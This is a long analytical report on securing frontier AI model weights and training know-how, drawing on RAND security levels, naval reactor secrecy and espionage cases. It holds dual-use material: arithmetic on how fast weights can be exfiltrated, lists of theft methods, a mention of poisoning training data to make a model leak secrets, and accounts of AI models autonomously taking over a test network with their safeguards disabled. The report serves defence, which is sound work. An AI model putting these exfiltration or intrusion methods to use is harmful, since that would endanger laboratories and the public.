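RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, ranging from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. Others include bribery and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Each extra copy of the weights file gives attackers another target, so protection starts with limiting the number of copies.

At security level 2 (SL2), the weights may be stored only on servers, never on laptops. At SL3, a small number of centrally managed copies are kept on machines not used for less secure work, and setting up a new copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. Companies have not always followed these modest rules. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a leader of an industry group on the subject, said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops.

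SL3 also changes how authorised people use the weights. None of them may read the file directly, and RAND offers three substitutes:

- a narrow set of functions that the security team has checked, such as one that accepts text and returns only the model's answer;
- a server on which researchers can run any code they like, but which can send out very little data;
- an isolated room where they can do anything with the weights, but which has no outside connections and where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device.

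The first is harder to build than it sounds, because even a function that returns only one chosen weight per call would reveal the whole model to someone who called it a trillion times. Much of the popular software for finding faults in models or studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights and satisfies none of the three conditions. Researchers would have to rebuild those tools or move their work into the isolated room.

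RAND suggested limits of 100 people for the server with restricted output, 50 for the isolated room and 20 for the ability to make copies. Some of the experts it interviewed believed that weights could not be secure unless a company cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Good interfaces make low limits easier to meet, because researchers who can do their work through a narrow function no longer have to be on the access list.

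### How long two terabytes take to leave

Limiting outgoing data helps protect model weights because the file is so large. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits a second carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so a thief could copy the file out in about 27 minutes, perhaps before anyone had read the first alarm. If outgoing data were limited to 1 gigabyte a day, the same theft would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years.

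A thief would not need the whole file. Rounding each weight to 4 bits shrinks the file in this example to a quarter of its original size, and the model still performs decently. Many models also have a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parts of the model process each word, and RAND warned that a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. The table applies both reductions.

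| Limit on outgoing data | Full file (2 terabytes) | 4-bit copy (500 gigabytes) | Quarter of the 4-bit copy (125 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 50 gigabytes a month | 40 months | 10 months | 10 to 11 weeks |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2,000 days | 500 days | 125 days |
| 5 per cent of the full file a year | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |

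The last limit is RAND's example for SL4, where hardware must enforce it, for instance through cables that cannot carry more. At SL3, software may enforce the limit, which covers only some connections. Fifty gigabytes a month is RAND's ceiling for an isolated network at SL5, where several people must also approve anything that leaves. Fifty researchers could together take out the same amount under the quota RAND suggested for SL3, which is 1 gigabyte a month each. That quota looks generous for a model of this size, because an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could have a usable part of the model within about three months. RAND seems to have had this in mind when it advised companies to set their limits as if the file were at least ten times smaller than it is.

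A slow theft can still go unnoticed, as Jonathan Toebbe's did for several years, so a company also has to add up what each account sends out over months. A limit on data sent over cables doesn't stop someone from copying the file to a disk, and a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. SL4 therefore bans phones, laptops and storage devices near the machines that hold the weights.

Limits on outgoing data work badly for a model with many customers. If ten million people each receive 10,000 tokens a day, at about four bytes of text per token, their answers total 400 gigabytes a day. A connection that can carry that much could carry out the whole file in five days. A company that sells access to its model must therefore rely on the narrow interface, which should let out only answers, and on software that detects unusual answers. RAND's experts argued heatedly over limits on outgoing data. Some called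 them incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The two groups may partly have had different uses of the model in mind.

### Encryption during use and isolated networks

Encryption protects a weight file stored on a disk, because a thief without the key cannot read it. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an attacker who controls the computer could then read them from its memory.

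Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. Part of the chip is sealed off from the rest of the computer, which cannot read it. The chip creates the decryption key there and never releases it, and only code that the company has checked and signed can run there. That code decrypts the weights, calculates the answer and sends out only the answer, so even an administrator with full control of the computer would see only encrypted data. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips were not ready for heavy use and did not protect against someone who physically opened the hardware.

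*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the technology still had gaps two years later. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to keep other software out of their memory, and commercial designs still do not cover physical attacks. There is also no good protection against an attacker who combines several permitted operations to leak data. Chip designers need years to add such features, so a company that wants them by the end of the decade has to ask for them now.

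A non-profit task force wrote this first draft of the standard with help from security staff at the leading laboratories, including OpenAI's head of information security. The standard is meant to let laboratories reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. It concentrates on what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

The design has two layers. The outer layer is a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. The inner layer consists of "weight enclaves", the only places where machines can read the weights. Nobody can type code directly into an enclave, because every program must be tested and digitally signed before it runs there. Researchers have more freedom in the outer network, where AI models can also run experiments on confined machines. The last barrier is a physical limit on the enclave's outgoing data.

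Each enclave has to fit inside one facility. If a company needs to move more data between enclaves than the limit allows, it must send encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and they list it as an open question. They have also not yet set the limit.

The rooms follow American rules for handling intelligence secrets. They have double doors that control entry, no wireless devices and usually no windows. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a well-equipped attacker could use to learn something. A shipyard could not easily work this way, because hundreds of fitters must work inside the hull. A data centre needs far fewer people in the room, so strict custody is more practical for weights than for a reactor under construction.

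The standard does not solve the problem of protecting the weights of a model that paying customers use. Thiergart and colleagues write mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating its own research and whose best models would be worth more used inside the company than sold to customers. RAND concluded in 2024 that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It considered SL5 out of reach at the time and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

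### Two people for every copy

Thiergart and colleagues require the two-person rule for important operations on the weights and for presence in the protected rooms. One way to enforce it is to split a cryptographic key between two custodians so that neither can unlock the file alone. This divides the power to copy the weights rather than knowledge of the design.

RAND's limit of 20 people who can make copies shows how much the rule could help. Assume the same independent 0.2 per cent chance of recruitment per person as in the earlier example. If any one custodian can copy the file, the chance of losing it is 1 − 0.998^20, or 3.9 per cent. If two must act together, the chance for *n* custodians with individual risk *p* is:

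chance of at least two spies = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

For 20 people this comes to about 0.07 per cent, roughly fifty times less.

| People who can copy the file | Loss if one is enough | Loss if two must collude |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.9% | 0.07% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 18.1% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 59% |

The two-person rule is much less useful when there are many custodians, because a group of a thousand could well include two spies. A company gains little by requiring two approvals if any two of its engineers can give them.

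The small figure for 20 people assumes that they act independently. A spy who needs a partner will look for one, as Walker did when he recruited his friend Jerry Whitworth. If one spy in ten managed to bring in a colleague, the chance of loss would be about 0.4 per cent, more than five times the figure in the table. The second person may also approve a request without reading it, and an attacker who can take over two people's computers does not need two disloyal people. At SL4, RAND recommends a delay of at least 24 hours before any change to the code that controls access, so that nobody can propose and approve a change overnight.

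Software flaws matter even more, because an attacker who exploits one may not need a custodian. If the chance of such an attack over the same period is 1 per cent, the total risk is 4.9 per cent without the two-person rule and 1.1 per cent with it. With the rule in place, the flaw accounts for nearly all the remaining risk, so adding a third approver would change almost nothing. RAND's levels therefore also require independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

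The figure of 0.2 per cent is a guess. Private companies can check only the records that the law lets them see, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether that is enough against the strongest intelligence services. At least one laboratory, Anthropic, has adopted the basic rule. Its stated practices include requiring several people to approve access to the systems on which it develops and runs its models, according to *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025).

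### Where the laboratories stand

The Financial Times report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below is the most recent public evidence of the leading laboratories' security levels. According to Faisal, Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise score, since outsiders may miss protections as well as weaknesses. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic could stop a state, because the company has acknowledged similar limits itself. According to Faisal, an August 2026 risk report from Anthropic described the security for its more capable models as not good enough. The report put sophisticated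 insiders, and state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met that standard and that Anthropic was investing heavily to meet it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy with the same exclusion. The policy covered criminal groups, corporate spies and the company's own employees, but it covered state programmes only if they used broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic also said in the policy that it expected to need protection against states later, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically. The disagreement is therefore about whether the company has reached SL3 or is slightly short of it. Nobody in the dispute says that it has reached SL4, the first level meant for ordinary state operations.

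In May 2025, Thiergart personally estimated that most frontier laboratories were between finishing SL2 and settling into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some far behind. If her estimate and the later reviews are both about right, the leaders moved by less than a level in a year and a half, although Thiergart and the later reviewers may have applied the scale differently.

The companies are now hiring people who know how states operate. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA. The head of Strider, a company that tracks state espionage, said that foreign services now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. RAND wanted the security team to include at least one person with hands-on experience of capable state attackers at SL3 and at least ten at SL4. Such recruits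 can advise on the other measures, but chips and buildings will still take years.

### When an attack costs fifty dollars

AI models that can break into networks make it less reliable to sort attackers by people, time and money, as RAND did.

On 1 December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a test of two OpenAI models on the hardest simulated company network it had built. Both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute had not planted a way in, so the models that succeeded had to find one. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

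The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with hacking, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave the models a head start. The network was also not a copy of an AI laboratory's. The result shows that a sum well within RAND's budget for an amateur can pay for work that used to require professionals, but it does not show that someone with $50 could steal a frontier model from a company at SL3. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

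Attackers may already be working this way. US officials who spoke to the New York Times suspect that hackers tied to China used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks, to enter several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). Their suspicion does not show how much of the work the tool did.

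Cheap attacks also let an attacker keep trying. At $50 a run, the $10,000 that RAND allows a single professional hacker buys 200 attempts. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance against a well-defended target, at least one would succeed 87 per cent of the time. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because a defence that stops one may stop them all, and each failure would warn a watchful security team. But a small group could now try far more often than RAND assumed in 2024. RAND did warn that its estimates of what each class of attacker could do applied to that time and might change substantially.

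Better software does not make some of a state's advantages easier to obtain. An AI model cannot easily bribe a custodian, place a loyal employee in a company or give its user legal protection. It also cannot exceed the capacity of a cable. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, copying the file out takes 2,000 days whether the attacker is a hobbyist, an intelligence service or a program. Defences that rely on the scarcity of skilled hackers will therefore weaken faster than physical limits and isolated networks. This strengthens the case for custody and suggests that a laboratory should judge its security by what current models can do rather than by the size of the group it expects to face.

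Defenders can use the same tools. Rao (2026) reported in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that bug hunters used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI's ChatGPT in September 2026. They were working under a programme meant to find weaknesses, so OpenAI could repair what they found. A laboratory with the strongest models can also search its own systems before anyone else has an equally capable model. It loses that advantage if a thief gets the weights, and the thief can also remove the safeguards that the institute had to switch off for its test.

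### Copying abilities without copying the file

Protecting the weights does not prevent distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. The company can acquire some of the rival model's abilities this way without obtaining its weights. The result is not the same model, and the company still needs computers, engineers and a model of its own to improve.

According to the September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, the six Chinese companies it names obtained the answers by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. They also went through cloud providers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The companies particularly wanted the models' written reasoning, which shows how a model reaches an answer and so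 gives the new model more to learn from. They also checked the quality of the answers to detect tampering by providers.

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They say Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. The advisory is more convincing about the existence of the campaigns than about the details. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. It is also hard to tell how good the Chinese models would have been without answers from American models.

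The measures that protect the file do little to stop an attacker who collects the model's answers, because the answers are so much smaller. A billion tokens of text take up about 4 gigabytes, one five-hundredth of the 2-terabyte file in the example. Limits on each account help only if the attacker has few accounts. At 100 tokens a second, a rate RAND mentions as a possible cap, collecting 5 billion tokens would take about 19 months with one account and 14 hours with a thousand.

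The agencies recommend three responses. Providers should look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum or a subscription with far more use than one person could generate. They should subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable, although a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. They should also compare records with cloud companies and other laboratories, since a campaign spread over many services may look ordinary to each provider.

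A navy has no equivalent problem because it does not give outsiders access to its reactors. A laboratory could prevent outsiders from distilling its best model by reserving it for its own staff. If it sells access, it can make distillation slower and more expensive, but it cannot stop every buyer from training another model on the answers while still providing useful ones.

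## Protecting training know-how held by many people

A laboratory that keeps its best model in-house to prevent distillation still has to let its own researchers know how to build the next one. This know-how is more like a reactor design than the weights are. A navy can use one reactor design for many ships, but only if it has the industry to build them, and many engineers need to know parts of the design to do their jobs. Training know-how can likewise be used for many models, requires computers, data and engineers to apply, and exists partly in people's heads.

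A laboratory cannot protect know-how and weights entirely separately, because someone who studies the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore start with custody of the weights and add measures for know-how. Their definition of algorithmic insights includes ideas and the code that implements them. It excludes the weights, raw data and public information, except public information that a company has built into a proprietary system. One training method may exist in code, in an internal document and in its inventors' memories, so a thief can copy the code, steal the document or persuade an inventor to talk. The study therefore describes a full set of measures for each class of attacker rather than matching particular defences to particular kinds of insight.

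### Forty-four ways to lose a method

The study, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published in July 2026, drew on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts came in person, ten more sent in worksheets, and the researchers interviewed eight experts at greater length. The experts judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well different measures would stop those attacks. The researchers turned these judgements into scores and adjusted the security levels where the defences looked too weak or too strong for the attacker. They describe the results in words but do not publish the scores.

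Three of the 20 experts specialised in human intelligence, which means getting secrets by recruiting, pressuring or deceiving people. Only one was listed as an AI researcher. So the group was probably better at judging how someone might steal a method than at judging how much it would help a rival.

The resulting list has 44 methods of attack. RAND had already listed 38 of them for weights, and the other six are new:

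- learning secrets from former employees;
- steering a conversation so that someone reveals a secret without noticing;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- watching or listening from outside the building;
- planting cameras or microphones inside it;
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

Most of these would yield far too little data to steal a file of weights, but could yield enough to steal an idea. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, testers obtained sensitive information by sight alone in 91 per cent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiments counted sensitive information of any kind, so a valuable training method would presumably be harder to find.

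One of the study's examples of planted microphones resembles the unproven story about Brest. In 2004 Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor. They bugged the cabinet room while the two countries were negotiating over oil.

The experts consistently named human intelligence as the most serious threat and rated it highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. A hobbyist who cannot train an agent and place him in a company can still ask a researcher a question at a conference dinner. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

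### One training recipe on four rungs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate compartmentalisation with an invented company whose training team has a recipe for producing a model of a given ability with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr Chen, on the data team, wants to know how well the recipe works with different mixtures of training data. In a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the company has better passwords and encrypted messages, but any employee can still open the training team's files.

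ISL2 introduces an informal need-to-know rule. Dr Chen asks her manager, who asks the leader of the training team. The leader sends a summary of how the results depend on the data, and only the leader's judgement keeps the full recipe out of the summary. Oppenheimer's rules at Los Alamos also relied on the judgement of group leaders. The rule is still an improvement, because an attacker who takes over Dr Chen's account gets only her team's files and the summary, rather than every team's files.

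At ISL3 the compartments have names, access lists and software that enforces them, though one of the study's tables already includes access lists at ISL2. The training team's compartment is called ALPINE and the data team's is called SUMMIT, and members sign a separate non-disclosure agreement for each. The owner of ALPINE authorises a summary, a member of the team writes it, and the company sends it to the data team through a channel that records the transfer. The monitoring software raises an alert because this is the first transfer from ALPINE to SUMMIT.

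The US Navy's rules for its suppliers set similar limits, as did the 1943 agreement between Chicago and Los Alamos. ISL3's alerts would help most against someone who collects material from many compartments, and less against someone like Jonathan Toebbe, who stole documents he received in his ordinary work. A member of ALPINE could do the same without asking another team for anything.

ISL4 gives each compartment its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controlled every SUMMIT server still could not decrypt ALPINE's files. Two members of ALPINE must approve Dr Chen's request. Her copy of the summary contains a unique marker that would identify it if it appeared elsewhere, and the operating system restricts where she can save anything she derives from it. The company may also circulate slightly different versions of the recipe to find out who leaked one. The Navy divided its cipher networks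 in a similar way, so a stolen key opened all the messages on one network but none on the others.

At ISL5 the two teams work in separate, shielded buildings with no network between them, and the company buys their equipment from separate suppliers. Nobody may belong to both compartments, and people who transfer between them must wait before starting. Dr Chen does not know who works in ALPINE, so she sends her request through administrators who cannot see the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff hand it over on a storage device under a two-person rule. Groves separated the Manhattan Project's sites and suppliers in a similar way.

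The study slightly overestimates the protection at the higher levels. It concludes that an attacker who takes over all of SUMMIT's computers at ISL5 would learn nothing about ALPINE, but Dr Chen's summary is on those computers. Suppose a rival has narrowed the recipe down to 1,000 plausible combinations of techniques. If each new fact rules out half of the remaining combinations, ten facts leave about one. One summary might contain only two or three such facts, but teams that depend on each other will exchange many summaries in a year.

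Someone also has to combine the recipe, the data and the model's architecture. In a shipyard, the people who do this work learn how the parts fit together, but a laboratory can leave some of it to software. One ISL3 measure is a system that assembles the sensitive components only while a job is running and then removes the assembled copy, so nobody has to combine them by hand for a routine training run. But the people who maintain the system may be able to read everything, and when a run fails, someone may have to examine all the parts together to find out why. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that completely separating staff is especially difficult in AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

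### Where naval practice departs from the ladder

The naval reactor programme does not match any single RAND security level. Some of its basic rules appear only at the highest level, but it does without some of RAND's other strict measures.

| Measure | RAND's level | US naval practice |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude foreign nationals | ISL5 | Applies even to an unclassified drawing of one valve |
| Allow work only at approved sites | ISL4, with no remote work at ISL5 | A supplier's employee may take an unclassified drawing off the premises but must keep it in their possession |
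| Let nobody work in two top compartments | ISL5 | Headquarters engineers make decisions about the whole plant |
| Require two people for access to the most sensitive material | ISL4 | Not part of the rules for a supplier's unclassified drawings |

The Navy can exclude foreigners from the start because it recruits and buys within one country, under a law that already treats reactor designs as secret. It can be less strict about where a supplier keeps the drawing of a valve because that drawing reveals little about the reactor. An AI company cannot count on a page of its training recipe revealing so little, since that page may contain the most valuable part.

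The Navy's example also gives little support for ISL5's ban on working in two compartments. Naval Reactors has run for decades with a headquarters and two laboratories in which some people know the whole plant. An AI laboratory that enforced the ban would be stricter than the programme it was copying, in a field where the parts may be harder to separate.

### A secret that fits in a sentence

Toebbe offered his buyer thousands of pages of reactor data, but a good training idea may fit on a single page, or about 2 kilobytes. Limiting outgoing data to 1 gigabyte a day would delay the theft of a large weight file for years, but that page could be sent in less than a fifth of a second. Someone could also memorise the idea and leave with it undetected by any search at the door.

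Training secrets can be shorter than a reactor design, but this difference is easy to exaggerate. Some nuclear secrets were also short, such as the principle of the plutonium bomb that Klaus Fuchs revealed, and the code for a complete training system is long. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect, so a company cannot assume that its most important secrets will also be its longest.

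A short secret is much more likely to leak when many people know it. Suppose each person who knows an idea has an independent 2 per cent chance of carelessly giving it away over several years. This invented figure is ten times the chance of recruitment in the earlier examples, because a slip needs no disloyalty. If 60 people know the idea, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.98^60, or 70 per cent. If ten people know it, the chance is 18 per cent. Compartments therefore reduce the risk from careless staff as well as from spies.

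People who leave make the problem worse. A company can cancel a researcher's access to the weights on their last day, but the researcher will still remember the methods. If 12 of the 60 people leave each year and the company replaces them, 120 people will have learned the idea after five years. If each has the same 2 per cent chance of letting it slip, the chance that at least one of them does rises to 91 per cent. Exit interviews and non-disclosure agreements, which the study recommends, may lower each person's chance but do not reduce the number who know. By then, though, the idea may have lost much of its value.

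### What a stolen recipe leaves out

Written instructions may be easy to steal but still hard to use. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi studied this problem using the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of people who designed them. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which can be written down in words or symbols, from tacit knowledge, which "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today). People acquire tacit knowledge through practice and from others who already have it.

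MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. They argued that if all design work stopped and the designers had no successors, the weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", even if the documents survived. A later generation would have to reinvent some of what the designers knew. If they are right, a spy who steals only the documents gets less than the full design.

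The Soviet bomb fits this argument but does not prove it. Even with reports from Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the Soviet Union did not test a plutonium bomb until August 1949, four years after the United States. Soviet scientists probably spent some of that time learning skills that the reports could not convey. But the Soviet Union also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which would have taken years even with help from the best American designers.

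Britain's purchase of a submarine reactor is perhaps better evidence, because Britain was entitled to the information it needed to make the plant itself. It still bought a finished one and training for the operators, so it evidently did not expect documents to be enough, at least if it wanted a submarine soon.

However, in the Nth Country Experiment, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to produce a credible design from unclassified information. They succeeded, according to Nautilus. This suggests that capable people can work out a design without learning from earlier designers. It does not show that they could have built the bomb, a stage at which the skills of machinists and explosives experts matter most.

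AI training has its own tacit knowledge. An experienced engineer may be able to tell from the early hours of a training run that it will fail, or know which of two published methods stops working on a larger model. People rarely write down everything they have learned about what does not work. A rival that steals the training recipe without this experience could spend months and a great deal of computing power repeating the original team's mistakes.

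Tacit knowledge protects a company only against the theft of documents. A rival that hires one of the engineers gets their experience and may not need the documents. Skills that are hard to write down also make the people who have them more attractive to recruiters.

### When AI agents can supply the skill

AI agents may also make up for missing experience. Suppose a stolen recipe leaves out 12 settings, each with three plausible values. If the settings do not affect each other, someone could test every value in 36 small training runs. An agent that can write code, start a run, read the results and try again could do this without an experienced engineer. If all the settings affect each other, there are 531,441 (3^12) combinations to consider, and the agent would need good judgement about which to try.

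Most real cases probably lie between these two. The argument from tacit knowledge is therefore weaker for AI than for the first atomic bombs, because a country with enough plutonium for one or two bombs could not test 36 versions. It is also weaker for AI than for reactors, because an agent might help interpret a stolen drawing but could not replace the welders and machinists who spend years making the heavy components.

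Experience should remain valuable longest where mistakes are expensive. Some problems appear only in the largest training runs, which even a rich company cannot repeat dozens of times. An agent trained on public text would have little information about these problems unless someone had published it. But agents working inside a leading laboratory could learn from its largest runs, and their records would put some of the engineers' unwritten knowledge into files that a thief could copy. The thief might not need its own agent, since it could rent one from the company it had robbed if that company sells access.

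A laboratory should therefore not rely on a stolen recipe being hard to use. That difficulty may offer substantial protection today against a weak rival, but it offers less against a rival with good engineers, and it will shrink as AI agents improve.

### Compartments at OpenAI

OpenAI has introduced some of the measures on RAND's ladder. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that the company tightened its security and vetted staff more thoroughly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. The Decoder, relaying a Financial Times report, described a practice called "information tenting", under which employees could work only on projects they had specific clearance for. Staff on the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI also introduced biometric access controls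 and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection.

Project names and access lists correspond to ISL3, and RAND lists biometric controls for high-risk areas at ISL4. Each level requires many other measures, so these alone do not place OpenAI at either. An employee's complaint to the Financial Times, reported in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, suggests that the compartments were rather large: "You either had everything or nothing." Like the single large compartment at Los Alamos, this arrangement keeps most staff from learning a secret, but one spy on the project could reveal nearly all of it. OpenAI has since refined the policy.

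The secrecy around Strawberry could also protect only part of what the team knew. The o1 model works through a problem step by step before it answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of such reasoning models as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and copy. Once OpenAI released o1, competitors knew that the approach worked, but the details of how OpenAI had trained the model could stay secret for longer.

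### Linwei Ding and the Google files

In the best-documented theft of AI know-how, Google software engineer Linwei Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Prosecutors said that he uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. The material covered the hardware and software, including chip designs, that Google's data centres use to train large models. Business Today (2026) reported that in 2023 Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large models. Prosecutors said the company's documents showed plans to reproduce and improve Google's computing platform.

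In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions but left the trade-secret convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

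On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

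The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This helped Ding's defence, but if a disorganised employee could remove thousands of pages over 11 months, a trained spy with the same access could presumably have done at least as well. Ding also took his own experience to the new company, so missing tacit knowledge would have been less of an obstacle than for an outsider with the same files.

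Ding received a much lighter sentence than Toebbe, who got more than 19 years. Toebbe wrote to a foreign government and asked for money, whereas Ding started a business. A foreign state could still benefit from such a business later, or encourage it without leaving evidence that would satisfy a court. The criminal law therefore protects AI companies less than it protects the Navy, at least when the person who takes the secrets has no provable link to a government.

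Ding also copied files, which can leave evidence. Someone who stole know-how by listening to colleagues might leave no record, and a prosecutor would then have little to show a jury.

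## Outside inspectors, contractors and AI agents inside laboratories

An AI laboratory also has to share some of its secrets with people who, unlike Linwei Ding at Google, are not its employees. Evaluators test its models, and auditors check its safety and security measures. Data-labelling firms recruit people to write and grade the examples that models learn from, and the instructions these people receive can reveal what a developer wants its next model to do. Cloud companies own many of the computers that store and run the models, and software suppliers run the systems that hold staff messages and personnel records. All of these outsiders have a legitimate reason for their access, as an inspecting engineer would have had at Brest in 1993. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, may read more of a laboratory's code and documents than any of them.

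If a laboratory kept evaluators out, the public would have only the company's word that its models are safe. Arms control inspectors have long faced a similar problem, because they need evidence about reactors and warheads whose designs they are not allowed to learn.

### Counting submarine fuel without seeing the reactor

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its inspectors usually measure the material and compare the result with the country's records. They cannot do this once the uranium is inside a submarine, because a navy will not let them into the reactor compartment and the measurements could reveal the core's design. This leaves a possible gap in the checks, since some naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium that could also be used in a bomb.

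Article 14 of Australia's agreement with the IAEA allows Australia to use nuclear material for submarine propulsion if it makes an arrangement with the agency (IAEA, 2023). The agency's 1972 model text for such agreements, INFCIRC/153, limits what inspectors can learn. The country must report the total quantity and composition of the material, but the agency's consent to the arrangement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

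Under a three-way agreement in force since January 2025, the United States and Britain can transfer nuclear material to Australia only once this arrangement exists, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna. The talks were still going on in June 2026. A statement from the mission mentions discussions on the "material balance area", a defined area where inspectors account for all nuclear material that enters or leaves.

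The three governments plan to deliver each reactor as a welded unit that needs no refuelling during the submarine's life. Inspectors could then count units instead of measuring uranium. Suppose eight submarines each carry 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or 4,000 kilograms in all. If every measurement were wrong by 1 per cent in the same direction, the total would be off by 40 kilograms. The IAEA assumes that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium could be enough for a bomb. Counting eight sealed units avoids this measurement error, as long as nobody has opened one.

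The terms under negotiation are confidential, but inspectors could record a unit's number and seal when it arrived and watch the yard close the hull over it. They could check during port visits that nobody had cut the hull open, and count the unit again when it left the ship decades later. They would never see the fuel, so they would have to rely on the supplier's account of what the unit first contained. Britain and the United States must report such transfers to the IAEA, so inspectors have a second set of records to compare with Australia's.

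Brazil is building its own submarine reactor and making its own fuel, so no foreign supplier can confirm what goes into the core. It is working on "special procedures" with the IAEA and a joint Brazilian-Argentine inspection agency, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. In 2004, Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant from inspectors behind panels, and the IAEA agreed to check the surrounding pipes and valves instead. Inspectors can track how much uranium enters and leaves enclosed equipment without knowing how the equipment works.

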